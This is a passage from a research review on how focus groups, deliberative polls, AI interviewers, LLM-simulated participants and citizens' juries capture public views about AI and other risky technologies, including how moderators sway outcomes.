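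*Opinions and Preferences of Blind and Low Vision Consumers Regarding Self-Driving Vehicles* (Brinkley et al., 2017) reports on focus groups with 38 people, who were optimistic about the cars but concerned that developers were not giving enough thought to their needs. Surveys about crash rates would miss this concern. A car that never crashes could still put a blind passenger at risk by stopping somewhere they can't identify.

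*A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Woodruff and colleagues, 2018) reports on workshops and interviews with 44 Americans from groups marginalised by race or class. Many had not known that algorithms could discriminate. Learning about it provoked strong negative feelings, and participants said it could substantially affect their trust in a company. In Bansak and Paulson's choice experiment, by contrast, fairness between groups mattered less to the average respondent than any other feature. People who expect to be treated unfairly may feel differently from the average respondent. However, the researchers raised the subject themselves, so we can't tell from the workshops how often participants would have thought of it unprompted.

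These studies predate today's AI agents and most robotaxi services, so newer focus groups would probably raise other concerns. Discussion can also uncover misunderstandings, such as those about the "careful and competent" benchmark in the British government's workshops.

### How a moderator can steer a discussion

The order of questions affects what people have in mind when they answer. A group that has just discussed a pedestrian's death will probably talk about safety differently from one that has just discussed drunk drivers. The point at which the moderator asks people to take a position also matters. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, tested this in Geneva with discussions about foreigners' political rights. Some participants had to take a position at the start, some did not, and others reflected first.

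Opinions changed most among people who did not have to take a position. These participants showed no learning, argued poorly, and were the most influenced by the group, so the change was not a sign of better discussion. A moderator who wants individual views on driverless taxis should therefore consider having people write down an opinion before anyone speaks.

Follow-up questions can suggest reasons that participants had not given. If a moderator asks "Is it the children you're worried about?", analysts may then count a simple yes as a concern about children. An open question such as "What makes you say that?" lets participants give their own reasons. Moderators may also probe the answers they find interesting and let others pass, which makes some reasons look better developed than they were.

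Moderators also choose whom to call on and when to interrupt someone who dominates the discussion. If they always call on whoever raises a hand first, they will mostly hear from confident people. Calling on quiet members brings in more views, but it can press people into inventing an opinion. Even a nod or a warmer tone can show the group which answers are welcome.

Participants' factual errors are the hardest thing for a moderator to handle. Suppose someone says that driverless taxis crash more often than human drivers. A moderator who corrects the claim becomes an authority on the subject, and others may stop voicing doubts, but staying silent lets the group reason from a mistake. As a compromise, the moderator can let the discussion continue, then read out a prepared fact with its source and ask whether it changes anyone's view. Researchers can then compare what people said before and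 after the correction.

### Experiments on moderators

Most controlled evidence on moderators comes from meetings that end in a decision, because votes are easier to compare than reasons. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran an experiment with 107 students in a politics course at Yale. The students, who did not know they were in a study, discussed their coursework and exams and held binding votes on them.

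Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned the students to 24 groups within their usual class times. A graduate student moderated each group, which spent 15 minutes on each decision before a secret ballot. Some moderators read out three neutral statements, at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion. Others read three statements that argued for one option, and they could also nod or shake their heads when students spoke.

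| Option the moderator favoured | Support with a neutral moderator | Effect of the moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Three short papers | 83% | Support rose by 14 points |
| One short paper and one long paper | 17% | Support rose by about 21 points |
| One exam on the whole course | 6% | Support for the alternative fell by about 20 points |
| A midterm and a final exam | 94% | Support rose by 6 points (no clear effect) |

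The effects were largest when moderators favoured the less popular option, partly because there was little room to increase support for the popular one. These effects are striking given how little the moderators did. Some moderators complained that the script had paralysed them, and a moderator who could improvise might have had more influence.

The biased statements combined an endorsement with an argument, so some students may have changed their minds because the argument was good. The results are also less certain than they look, because Spada and Vreeland's statistical tests treated the students as independent even though members of a group heard the same moderator and influenced one another. With only 24 groups, a few unusual discussions could have changed the results considerably.

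The rules of discussion seem to have mattered too. In some groups, students could speak for only a minute at a time, and no one could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. These rules raised support for the less popular coursework option by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator did by arguing for it, but had no clear effect on the vote about exams. Rules that seem neutral can change the outcome, perhaps by giving people with unpopular views a chance to explain them.

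Moderators have also influenced public consultations. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examines a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The identity of the meeting's leader accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' conclusions, which tended to match the leader's own preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the discussions could have influenced the leaders as well.

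Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys (2020), in *Three Facets of Political Inequality*, studied 188 meetings about public services in Kampala, Uganda. They randomly assigned about half to leaders from the city authority and the rest to trained outsiders. Each group decided on five topics, such as whether to raise fees to pay for more services. For four of the five, differences between leaders accounted for 9% to 35% of the variation in groups' decisions. A figure of 100% would mean that knowing who led a meeting was enough to predict the group's decision perfectly.

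City officials favoured higher fees, while only a minority of residents did. In meetings led by officials, the odds that a group chose higher fees over lower ones were about four times as high as in other meetings. There is weaker evidence that these groups were also more likely to conclude that the city authority was heading in the right direction. Bosancianu and colleagues point out that people may simply have told officials what they thought the officials wanted to hear. A focus group about robotaxis could have the same problem if the operator's staff ran it.

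The leaders themselves reported what their groups had decided, so some of their apparent influence could come from how they summed up the views of a divided group.

In Kampala, men also spoke for about two minutes more than women on average, a large difference when a typical participant spoke for five to seven minutes. However, the groups' decisions were not consistently closer to the views men had expressed beforehand. Unequal speaking time may distort the results of a focus group more, because those results are a record of what people said.

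Some studies have not found that moderators sway opinions. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020) reports an experiment in Tanzania in which a nationally representative sample discussed how to use natural gas revenue. According to DRG Links' *On deliberative decision-making and disputed elections*, the facilitators' views did not drive the changes in opinion. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment that compared active and passive moderators who kept their opinions to themselves, and found no robust differences in participants' policy views. Moderators seem to have the most influence when participants know or can guess the moderators' opinions.

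### Software as the moderator

Software can run a discussion without expressing a view. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people have used since 2018. Small groups, ideally of 8 to 15 people, meet by video without a human moderator. Its developers designed the platform for deliberative polls, which the next section covers, but its rules address problems that also arise in focus groups.

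Participants click a button to join a visible queue and usually get 45 seconds to speak. Anyone who has been quiet for about three minutes receives a private message encouraging them to contribute. The organisers check arguments for and against each proposal in advance, and the screen displays them. The group votes on when to move to the next item, but the software moves them on if they run too far over time. If the software detects abusive language, it polls the other participants and alerts a human supervisor.

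The platform doesn't correct false statements, a rule taken from Stanford's instructions to human moderators. Instead, it shows everyone the same prepared information. This avoids correcting a participant in public, but a false claim that the organisers did not anticipate can go unanswered.

The best evidence that software can replace a human moderator comes from a Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues summarise. Researchers randomly assigned participants to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or to meet on the software platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A study in Nepal, in which participants used only audio, had mostly the same result.

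Random assignment makes these studies more convincing than an earlier comparison, in which participants on the platform were about as satisfied as people at a separate in-person event on a similar topic. But similar shifts in opinion don't prove that the discussions were unbiased. If the organisers had left out an important argument, opinions could have shifted in the same direction in every format.

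Software removes several biases of human moderators, who may nod at answers they like, tire by the last session or call on confident speakers first. But it also applies its designers' choices to every group. A uniform 45-second speaking limit, for example, is harder on someone who is using a second language or describing a complicated experience. In 2022, the platform hosted an international deliberation on bullying in virtual worlds with 7,863 participants in 890 rooms. With a different human moderator in each room, many of their individual leanings would have cancelled out. A slanted question in the software would have biased every room in the same direction, so comparing the rooms could not have revealed it.

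Some software also contributes arguments to the discussion. The Stanford platform's messages to quiet participants sometimes mention whichever prepared argument the group has discussed least. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot asked small groups whether they had considered a particular argument. In two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups with the bot raised a wider range of arguments than groups without it, even when people knew it was an AI. This may help a group reach a better-informed decision, but in a focus group it would make it harder to tell which concerns people already had and which came from the software.

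Software that writes up a group's conclusions can bring back the advantage of talkative people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,947 discussions between AI agents representing invented people. The agents discussed how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities, and another AI drafted each group's decision. Agents that wrote longer messages or spoke later had more influence on the final budget. The drafting AI may have given more weight to long or recent messages, or the other agents may have. Researchers who use AI to summarise human discussions should check for the same pattern.

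### AI interviewers

AI interviewers question people one at a time and choose follow-up questions based on their answers. Nobody can dominate the conversation, and a company can interview thousands of people at once. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), Anthropic had its AI model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. Interviewing that many people helps find rare concerns. But people may be more polite about AI when they are talking to one, much as Kampala's residents may have been more polite about the city authority in front of its staff.

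*AInterviewer* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to a chat interview with either an AI or a trained human. Human interviewers got longer answers to each question, though the difference was not statistically significant. The AI collected more text overall because it wrote its questions faster.

*Can AI interview?* (2026), which appears to analyse the same trial, found no significant difference between AI and human interviewers in how specific or relevant the answers were. The result for relevance is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny difference. For specificity, human interviewers could still get answers that score half a point higher on a five-point scale. A difference of that size would matter in research on risk, where "I'd want to be able to stop it" is much less useful than an answer that explains when and how.

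An interviewer can ask more questions without asking better ones. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 65% of 66 respondents agreed that the AI had kept the interview on topic, but only 20% thought its follow-up questions had helped them give more detail. The same share found its questions repetitive. The paper also warns that AI-written summaries can omit or change details, so researchers should check them.

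An AI interviewer that tends to ask leading questions affects the whole study, whereas a human interviewer who does so affects only their own interviews. Researchers can check for this tendency before the study starts. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes a system that tests AI interviewers in simulated interviews. It uses a second AI to count leading and unclear questions in the transcripts, and rates how well the interviewer adapts to what people say. People should still read a sample of the transcripts, because the second AI may miss the same kinds of leading questions that the interviewer asks.

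### Checks on the moderator's influence

A scripted guide prevents moderators from describing a risk differently to different groups. Moderators should read the main questions, failure rates and factual corrections word for word, because those are the parts most likely to change an answer. They need more freedom with follow-up questions, since they can't predict what participants will say, but they can choose from a list of neutral prompts.

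Using several moderators helps only if researchers assign them carefully. Suppose researchers hold 12 focus groups on driverless taxis, three in each of four cities, with one moderator per city. If the groups in one city talk mostly about job losses, the reason could be the city or the moderator. Randomly assigning moderators so that each works in several cities makes it easier to tell which. Twelve groups are too few to measure a moderator's effect precisely, but researchers can check whether a concern comes up with every moderator.

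With software, the equivalent is to randomly assign groups to different versions of the agenda, prompts or AI model. The Stanford platform already does something similar by randomly skipping some of the messages meant for quiet participants, so that researchers can estimate whether the messages make people speak.

When a group has to reach a conclusion, members should record their own views in private, so that the result doesn't depend on the moderator's summary. Researchers should disclose who employed the moderators and publish transcripts, with names removed, that include everything the moderator or software said. Coders can then mark whether participants raised each concern themselves or only after a prompt, and readers can check the coding.

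## Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is an attempt to count informed opinions. Focus groups reveal people's reasons but not how many people share them, and ordinary surveys count opinions that respondents may have formed on the spot. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method. He directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has helped to run most of the deliberative polls about AI.

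### How the method works

A typical poll has six steps:

1. Researchers survey a random sample before anyone has received information about the topic.
2. They randomly divide the people who are willing to take part into participants and a control group, which only answers the surveys.
3. Participants read or watch a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check it for balance.
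4. Small groups discuss the proposals, guided by a moderator or by software, and agree on questions for experts.
5. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of all the groups.
6. Participants and controls answer the original survey again, each on their own.

Unlike a citizens' assembly, a deliberative poll doesn't require its groups to agree or write recommendations. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the result as representing what the whole public would think under good conditions. It also considers the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that if deliberation changes opinions a lot, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them.

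The control group shows how much opinions would have changed without deliberation. Suppose researchers ask whether AI agents should be allowed to pay medical bills, and 200 people deliberate while another 200 only answer the surveys. The figures below are invented.

| Would allow it | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% | 58% | +18 points |
| Control group | 42% | 47% | +5 points |

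The controls may have moved 5 points because of something in the news, or because answering the first survey made them think. The estimated effect of deliberating is therefore the participants' 18-point change minus those 5 points, or 13 points. Comparing only the final figures would give 11 points, which is too low because the participants started 2 points behind. With groups of this size, chance could easily shift the estimate by about 10 points in either direction.

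Control groups do change their answers between surveys. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online polls that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held with Stanford in 2022 and 2023. The controls' answers generally moved closer together, although they had received no briefing and discussed nothing. Without a control group, researchers could mistake this convergence for a consensus produced by the discussion.

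Goyal and colleagues also examined whether deliberation changes the order of participants' support, so that someone who supported a proposal more than another person before the event supports it less afterwards. Participants' positions relative to one another changed more than the controls' did on 97% of questions in the 2022 poll and 93% in the 2023 poll. This suggests that many people reconsidered their views individually instead of all moving in the same direction. Some of these changes cancel out, so the average can stay the same even when people change their minds.

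### Polls about AI

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI systems.

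These topics matter to the applicants and patients affected by an algorithm's decisions, but the samples are small. The margin of error is about 7 points for a percentage from 202 people and about 14 points for one from 52. The Colorado sample could detect a large change in opinion but not a modest one.

A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised with Microsoft, Meta, PayPal and other companies that might profit from such agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to high-risk tasks if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted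 to know when they were dealing with an agent.

This goes a little further than the Collective Intelligence Project's survey because it presents approval as a condition for accepting a use that otherwise worries people, which is how people think about a tolerable risk. The lab announced another forum for 2026 with more companies, but no results appear to have come out.

A separate pair of polls with Meta covered AI-powered wearable devices, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. *Information Technology*, a news page of Stanford's institute for international studies, summarises the views of 300 Americans and 250 Indians. Both groups strongly supported letting users control when the devices capture data. Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use the devices even in public places, while Indians slightly preferred government rules there. Controls that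 only the wearer can operate don't protect the bystanders whom the glasses record.

Meta's 2023 poll about chatbots was much larger. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who considered 38 proposals over a weekend. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries.

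| Thought AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These changes in participants' views are not adjusted for changes in the control groups, so they may overstate or understate the effect of deliberating. In Spain and the United States, the share of participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points. People can learn about a technology's faults and still come to see it more favourably, perhaps because they learn about its uses at the same time.

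The share of Americans in the poll who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some of the change in attitudes may have come from trying a chatbot rather than from the briefing or the discussion.

*Enhancing public sector AI* (Arnesen) describes a Norwegian experiment on AI in public decisions. The 207 participants, selected at random from the national population register, attended a five-hour online event. One group discussed AI and the other discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. The AI group considered whether officials should use AI to predict how long people will be on sick leave, to settle refugees in municipalities and to inform parole decisions.

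Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* that people who discussed AI reported a larger increase in their knowledge of it than the control group did. They also became more supportive of using it in public-sector decisions. Most ended up somewhat in favour, though less so for parole, where a mistake could keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous.

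However, participants rated their own knowledge, and people who have just spent five hours on a topic may feel better informed than they are. A test with right and wrong answers is more convincing. South Korea's 2020 deliberation on spent nuclear fuel included one, and the share of correct answers about energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*.

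### Two half-built nuclear reactors

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens to accept or reject a particular dangerous system, which none of the AI polls did. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on scrapping two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but they were already almost 29% complete. His government suspended construction and set up a commission to consult the public. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2017) reported that Moon had vowed to accept the result.

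The commission interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and invited 500 of them to deliberate. The panel received a 70-page book, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. The commission wrote two chapters, one on the poll and one on nuclear power, and the main groups for and against the reactors each wrote one. After a month of study, the panel met for three days in October.

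In the final survey, 59.5% of the 471 members wanted to complete the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, notes that the gap was far larger than the 3.5-point margin of error. The commission recommended finishing the reactors.

Slightly more than half of the panel's members still wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, so the panel was not endorsing the technology in general. Someone can consider nuclear power too risky to expand and still think it wasteful to abandon two partly built reactors. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating acceptance of one system as acceptance of a whole technology, or the reverse.

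The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* criticises the result as an example of the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with a project because of what they have already spent. It also argues that most members had heard for decades, at school and in the media, that nuclear power was the energy of the future. A month of balanced briefing may not offset that. The sunk cost argument is weaker, because a partly built reactor costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, and that is a legitimate reason to continue. But the vote can't show whether the panel would have approved the two reactors if construction had not begun.

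### Who takes part

Most people won't give up a weekend to discuss AI. Meta's 2023 poll shows how many drop out at each stage.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest in taking part | 5,476 |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 |
| Took part | 1,545 |

Fewer than one in ten of the people surveyed took part in the event. Chang and colleagues think the results generalise to each country's population because they weighted the answers to match it. But weighting by characteristics such as age, gender and education can't correct for an unusual interest in the subject. About 60% of participants said they had used a chatbot before the event, which took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

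Unequal drop-out also weakens the comparison with the control group. Of the people invited, 39% took part, whereas 74% of the controls completed their second survey, which took much less time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but they may differ later if the less interested people drop out mainly from one of them. Subtracting the controls' change corrects for different starting points, but it doesn't help if the people who turn up are also the most willing to change their minds.

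The Norwegian experiment reduces this problem because the people who discussed carbon storage also had to attend for five hours, so both groups probably lost the same kinds of people. Drop-out can be very low once an event begins. At Shin-Kori, 471 of the 478 people who attended the orientation answered the final survey, perhaps because they knew the president had promised to follow their decision. By contrast, Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups of an Indian poll on AI completed the second survey.

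Even when most people decline, those who attend can resemble the population. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a summary of a Norwegian project on algorithms in government, reports on research that used population records to compare participants with non-participants. Participants in two polls, including one on AI, were fairly representative socially and demographically. Young people and immigrants, who often don't vote, were well represented without special recruitment. People were more willing to attend if the organisers paid more and didn't require them to reveal their opinions publicly. Population records can't show whether participants were already keener on AI than non-participants, so researchers also need to compare the two groups' opinions in the first survey.

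### Whether the briefing or the discussion changes minds

If the briefing produces most of the change in opinion, a regulator could mail it to a larger sample and skip the expensive discussions. A design with only two surveys can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussions, because participants receive both between the surveys.

The Shin-Kori commission surveyed its panel between the stages, and the balance of opinion changed little at either stage. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, calculate that among members who had chosen a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction before they received information, 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session.

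However, these percentages leave out undecided members. According to the commission, about 36% of the panel was undecided at the start, 25% before the three-day session and 3% after it. The discussions and expert sessions helped undecided members make up their minds, but these members split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already chosen.

Norwegian research found something similar. In *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies*, Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues (2026) compared people who deliberated about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air with a control group. Deliberation made participants more confident in their assessments, but it significantly changed their rating of only one of five methods. A regulator who looks only at average opinions would miss this benefit.

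An experiment within a poll can isolate the effect of discussion more reliably. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues ran one in New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results in 2010. Everyone received the same briefing, but half of the participants discussed an airport expansion first and the other half started with sharing tax revenue between towns. Discussion had little effect on opinions about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue, and a larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had considered. As a topic, AI agents are probably more like revenue sharing, since many people have not yet thought about what they would let an agent do.

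Goyal and colleagues analysed transcripts of discussions in 116 small groups from a 2021 poll of American students. When more people in a group spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion moved further in its favour. Members who had not spoken on that topic also moved, though slightly less. The relationship was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but new information made no comparable difference.

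One would expect this if people respond to good reasons, but it doesn't prove that the discussion caused the change. The first survey took place before the briefing. If the briefing had already persuaded most members of a group, they would have spoken in favour and also given more favourable answers in the second survey. Researchers could check this by adding a survey just before the discussion, as the South Korean commission did.

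### Whether the new opinions last

Participants in the Norwegian experiment completed their second survey at the end of the five-hour event, when the arguments were still fresh in their minds. Their answers might change after a month of ordinary news or a first bad experience with an AI agent.

The best evidence of lasting effects comes from America in One Room, a 2019 poll in which more than 500 American voters discussed issues such as immigration and healthcare. About a year later, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed participants and controls again and found significant differences in how the two groups had voted. Deliberation can therefore have lasting effects on behaviour, but this doesn't show that opinions about particular risks last. Opinions about AI may not last as long as opinions about healthcare because AI systems change so quickly. A regulator who relied on a deliberative poll to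 set a threshold would need to survey the same people again later, and perhaps hold a new poll after a major change in the technology.

### Getting from safeguards to failure rates

The AI polls have mostly asked people to rate proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10 in Meta's case. Like ordinary surveys about AI agents, they show which safeguards people want but not how often people would accept a system failing.

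The Shin-Kori question was more concrete, but it didn't produce a failure rate either. The panel judged two reactors as a whole, including their cost, electricity and accident risk. Members who voted to finish them may have accepted the risk or believed that an accident couldn't happen.

Researchers could use the same method to ask about failure rates. Both surveys could include a version of Liu and colleagues' ladder for agents that make payments. The briefing could explain what a wrong payment usually costs and how often banks recover the money. Experts could answer questions about how many mistakes users catch, since people who have to approve 40 payments may stop reading them.

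Suppose that after deliberating, half of participants would accept one wrong payment in 10,000 from an agent acting alone and one in 1,000 from an agent that needs approval. Requiring approval would raise the failure rate they accept tenfold. If the control group's answers stayed the same, researchers would also know how much of that difference came from learning about the safeguard. Participants would have enough time to discuss what such small probabilities mean, a major advantage over an ordinary survey.

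### Language models as substitutes for participants

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They give a model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. Jang and colleagues tested this method by simulating the Shin-Kori poll with six models.

For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated participants, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation of a real respondent to the commission's first survey. The simulated participants answered a survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table compares the real panel with two of the six models, counting only participants who chose a side.

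| Wanted to resume construction | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

Before any information was provided, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting it. A government that had relied on any of them would have halted construction, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it.

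When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, all of them correctly named the outcome of the real poll, so their mismatch with the real panel wasn't simply due to missing knowledge of the case. Giving the plant a fictional name to keep the models from using that knowledge didn't bring any of them more than 2 points closer to the panel.

Much of the change in the simulated participants' positions didn't depend on hearing anyone else. When Jang and colleagues repeated the debates so that each participant saw only its own statements, the final results differed by at most 9 points. The original debates had looked convincing because participants gave reasons, responded to one another and often changed sides. In another test, simulated participants received an argument against their position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when it was labelled as their own earlier statement. Fewer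 switched when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

The simulation was simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. It also described each person with only five facts, so better profiles might improve the results. When Jang and colleagues told each simulated participant how the real person had first answered, the final results came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the models kept to the side they had been given.

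Simulated people also resemble one another too closely. Jang and colleagues asked for a first and second choice from several options on other policy questions. Two real South Koreans of the same sex and similar age, education and region made the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated ones did so 46% to 47% of the time. This is a serious flaw for research on risk tolerance, because the failure rate a regulator permits may depend on how many people are much more cautious than average, and a simulation could get the average right without showing how many such people there are.

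When AI models simulate a community's residents, the choice of model can affect the answers more than the choice of community. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, used each of three models to simulate 1,000 residents of Taylor County, Texas, and asked them about a proposed data centre. Of the residents simulated by GPT-5, 20% expected its economic effects to be positive, compared with 91% of those simulated by Qwen-Max, a Chinese model. About 40% of the GPT-5 residents distrusted the government's ability to regulate the project, but almost none of the Qwen-Max residents did. The study's simulations cost about $36 in total, so a developer could easily run several models and publish the most favourable result. Wu and colleagues describe a way to calibrate such answers against a small survey of real residents, but did not carry it out.

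Jang and colleagues think simulated debates are more promising for finding arguments, though they have not tested whether the arguments reflect those real people would make. Organisers of a deliberative poll could use such debates to look for gaps in a draft briefing, then let real participants judge the arguments.

An AI agent could also speak for a real person who has told it their views. Anthis and colleagues tried this with 746 people, who preferred it to giving their views to a single AI model that would then decide. Most would still rather have taken part in the discussion themselves. The researchers recommend using such agents to extend human participation rather than replace it, for example by covering more meetings than a person could attend.

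## Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries

A citizens' assembly, unlike a deliberative poll, ends with recommendations that its members write and approve together. Members can therefore propose safeguards that no questionnaire mentioned, but they may also settle on vague wording because everyone can accept it. A citizens' jury is a smaller, shorter version, usually with 12 to 24 members and lasting two to seven days, according to *Democratising decisions about technology*, a toolkit from the RSA, a British charity that has run a jury on AI.

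### From lottery to agreed text

Organisers often select members by drawing lots twice. In 2024, Belgium convened a panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The organisers sent invitations to 16,200 randomly selected people, and 1,170 volunteered. They then drew 60 members from the volunteers, balanced by language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation and origin (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). Without this balancing, most members would have been the kinds of people who volunteer most readily. Members received €320, childcare and interpretation, and only three dropped out over three weekends.

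Members then learn, discuss and draft. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people did this over four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. On the first day, they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from a professor at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and talked with two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard from experts again and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. On the third, they reduced these to five and set objectives for each. On the last day, small groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, edited the wording and voted on which to keep.

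Agreement on a text means something different from a majority in a poll. The Belgian panel approved all nine of its main messages almost unanimously, but members were voting on whether to include each message in the report. A member could vote yes while disagreeing with parts of a message or thinking it unimportant. One member abstained on the message about human oversight even though he agreed with it, because he felt he had been able to contribute little to the debate.

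Organisers also ask members to consider what is best for society, not just for themselves. Assemblies therefore address the citizen question (what the rules should be) more directly than surveys about whether people would use a system.

### The British juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two British juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, rather than selecting them by lot from the population. They chose 36 of the 451 applicants to resemble the English population (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021).

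The jurors first heard from four experts. One described the trade-off, one explained the law, one argued for accuracy and one argued for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI:

- **Stroke:** diagnosing strokes in the National Health Service (NHS)
- **Kidney transplants:** matching donated kidneys to NHS patients
- **Recruitment:** choosing which job applicants a company should shortlist
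- **Criminal justice:** choosing which offenders the police should send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, helped to commission the juries. For each use, jurors chose between three imaginary systems, which the ICO's report *Project explAIn* (2019) describes as 75%, 85% and 95% accurate. The least accurate gave a full explanation, so people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. The middle one showed which factors mattered but not how, and the most accurate gave no explanation. The organisers chose these figures to make the choices clear, not to match the performance of real systems.

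| System chosen | Stroke | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors who rejected the most accurate system accepted a higher failure rate, giving up at least 10 percentage points of accuracy for an explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 5 did so for strokes and 3 for kidneys, compared with 27 for recruitment and 28 for criminal justice. The 15 who chose a full explanation in criminal justice accepted 25 wrong decisions per 100 instead of 5. People in the British choice experiment on permits would likewise give up 10 points or more for a right of appeal. Jurors may have valued explanations for a similar reason, since it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing how the system reached it.

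The jurors voted on each case only after discussing it, so the results don't show how far the evidence changed their minds. The closest thing to an earlier measure is a question on their application, to which 23 of the 36 answered that they were not very comfortable or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved. Most jurors nevertheless chose the unexplained system in both health cases. They may have changed their minds, or objected to automation in general but not to accurate diagnosis.

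### Why the health cases came out differently

In the health cases, jurors thought that a fast, correct decision could save a life and that an explanation could wait. They also doubted that patients could make much use of an explanation. Some pointed out that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. For transplants, jurors wanted to avoid wasting a kidney on a poor match, and they expected doctors to keep telling patients the result and answering their questions.

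Jurors thought an explanation would be more useful to a rejected job applicant, who could use it to improve the next application or challenge a biased decision. They also doubted that there was always one best person for a job, which made it less clear what an "accurate" shortlist would be. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and doubted that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. They thought an explanation could help offenders understand what they needed to change.

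People's expectations of human decision-makers also mattered. According to the ICO, only one juror thought AI should explain its decisions where a human normally wouldn't. No juror wanted explanations in every situation.

The choice of witnesses may explain part of the difference. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, the witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. A kidney patient can help jurors imagine the harm an error would do, and a rejected applicant might have helped them imagine being turned down without an explanation.

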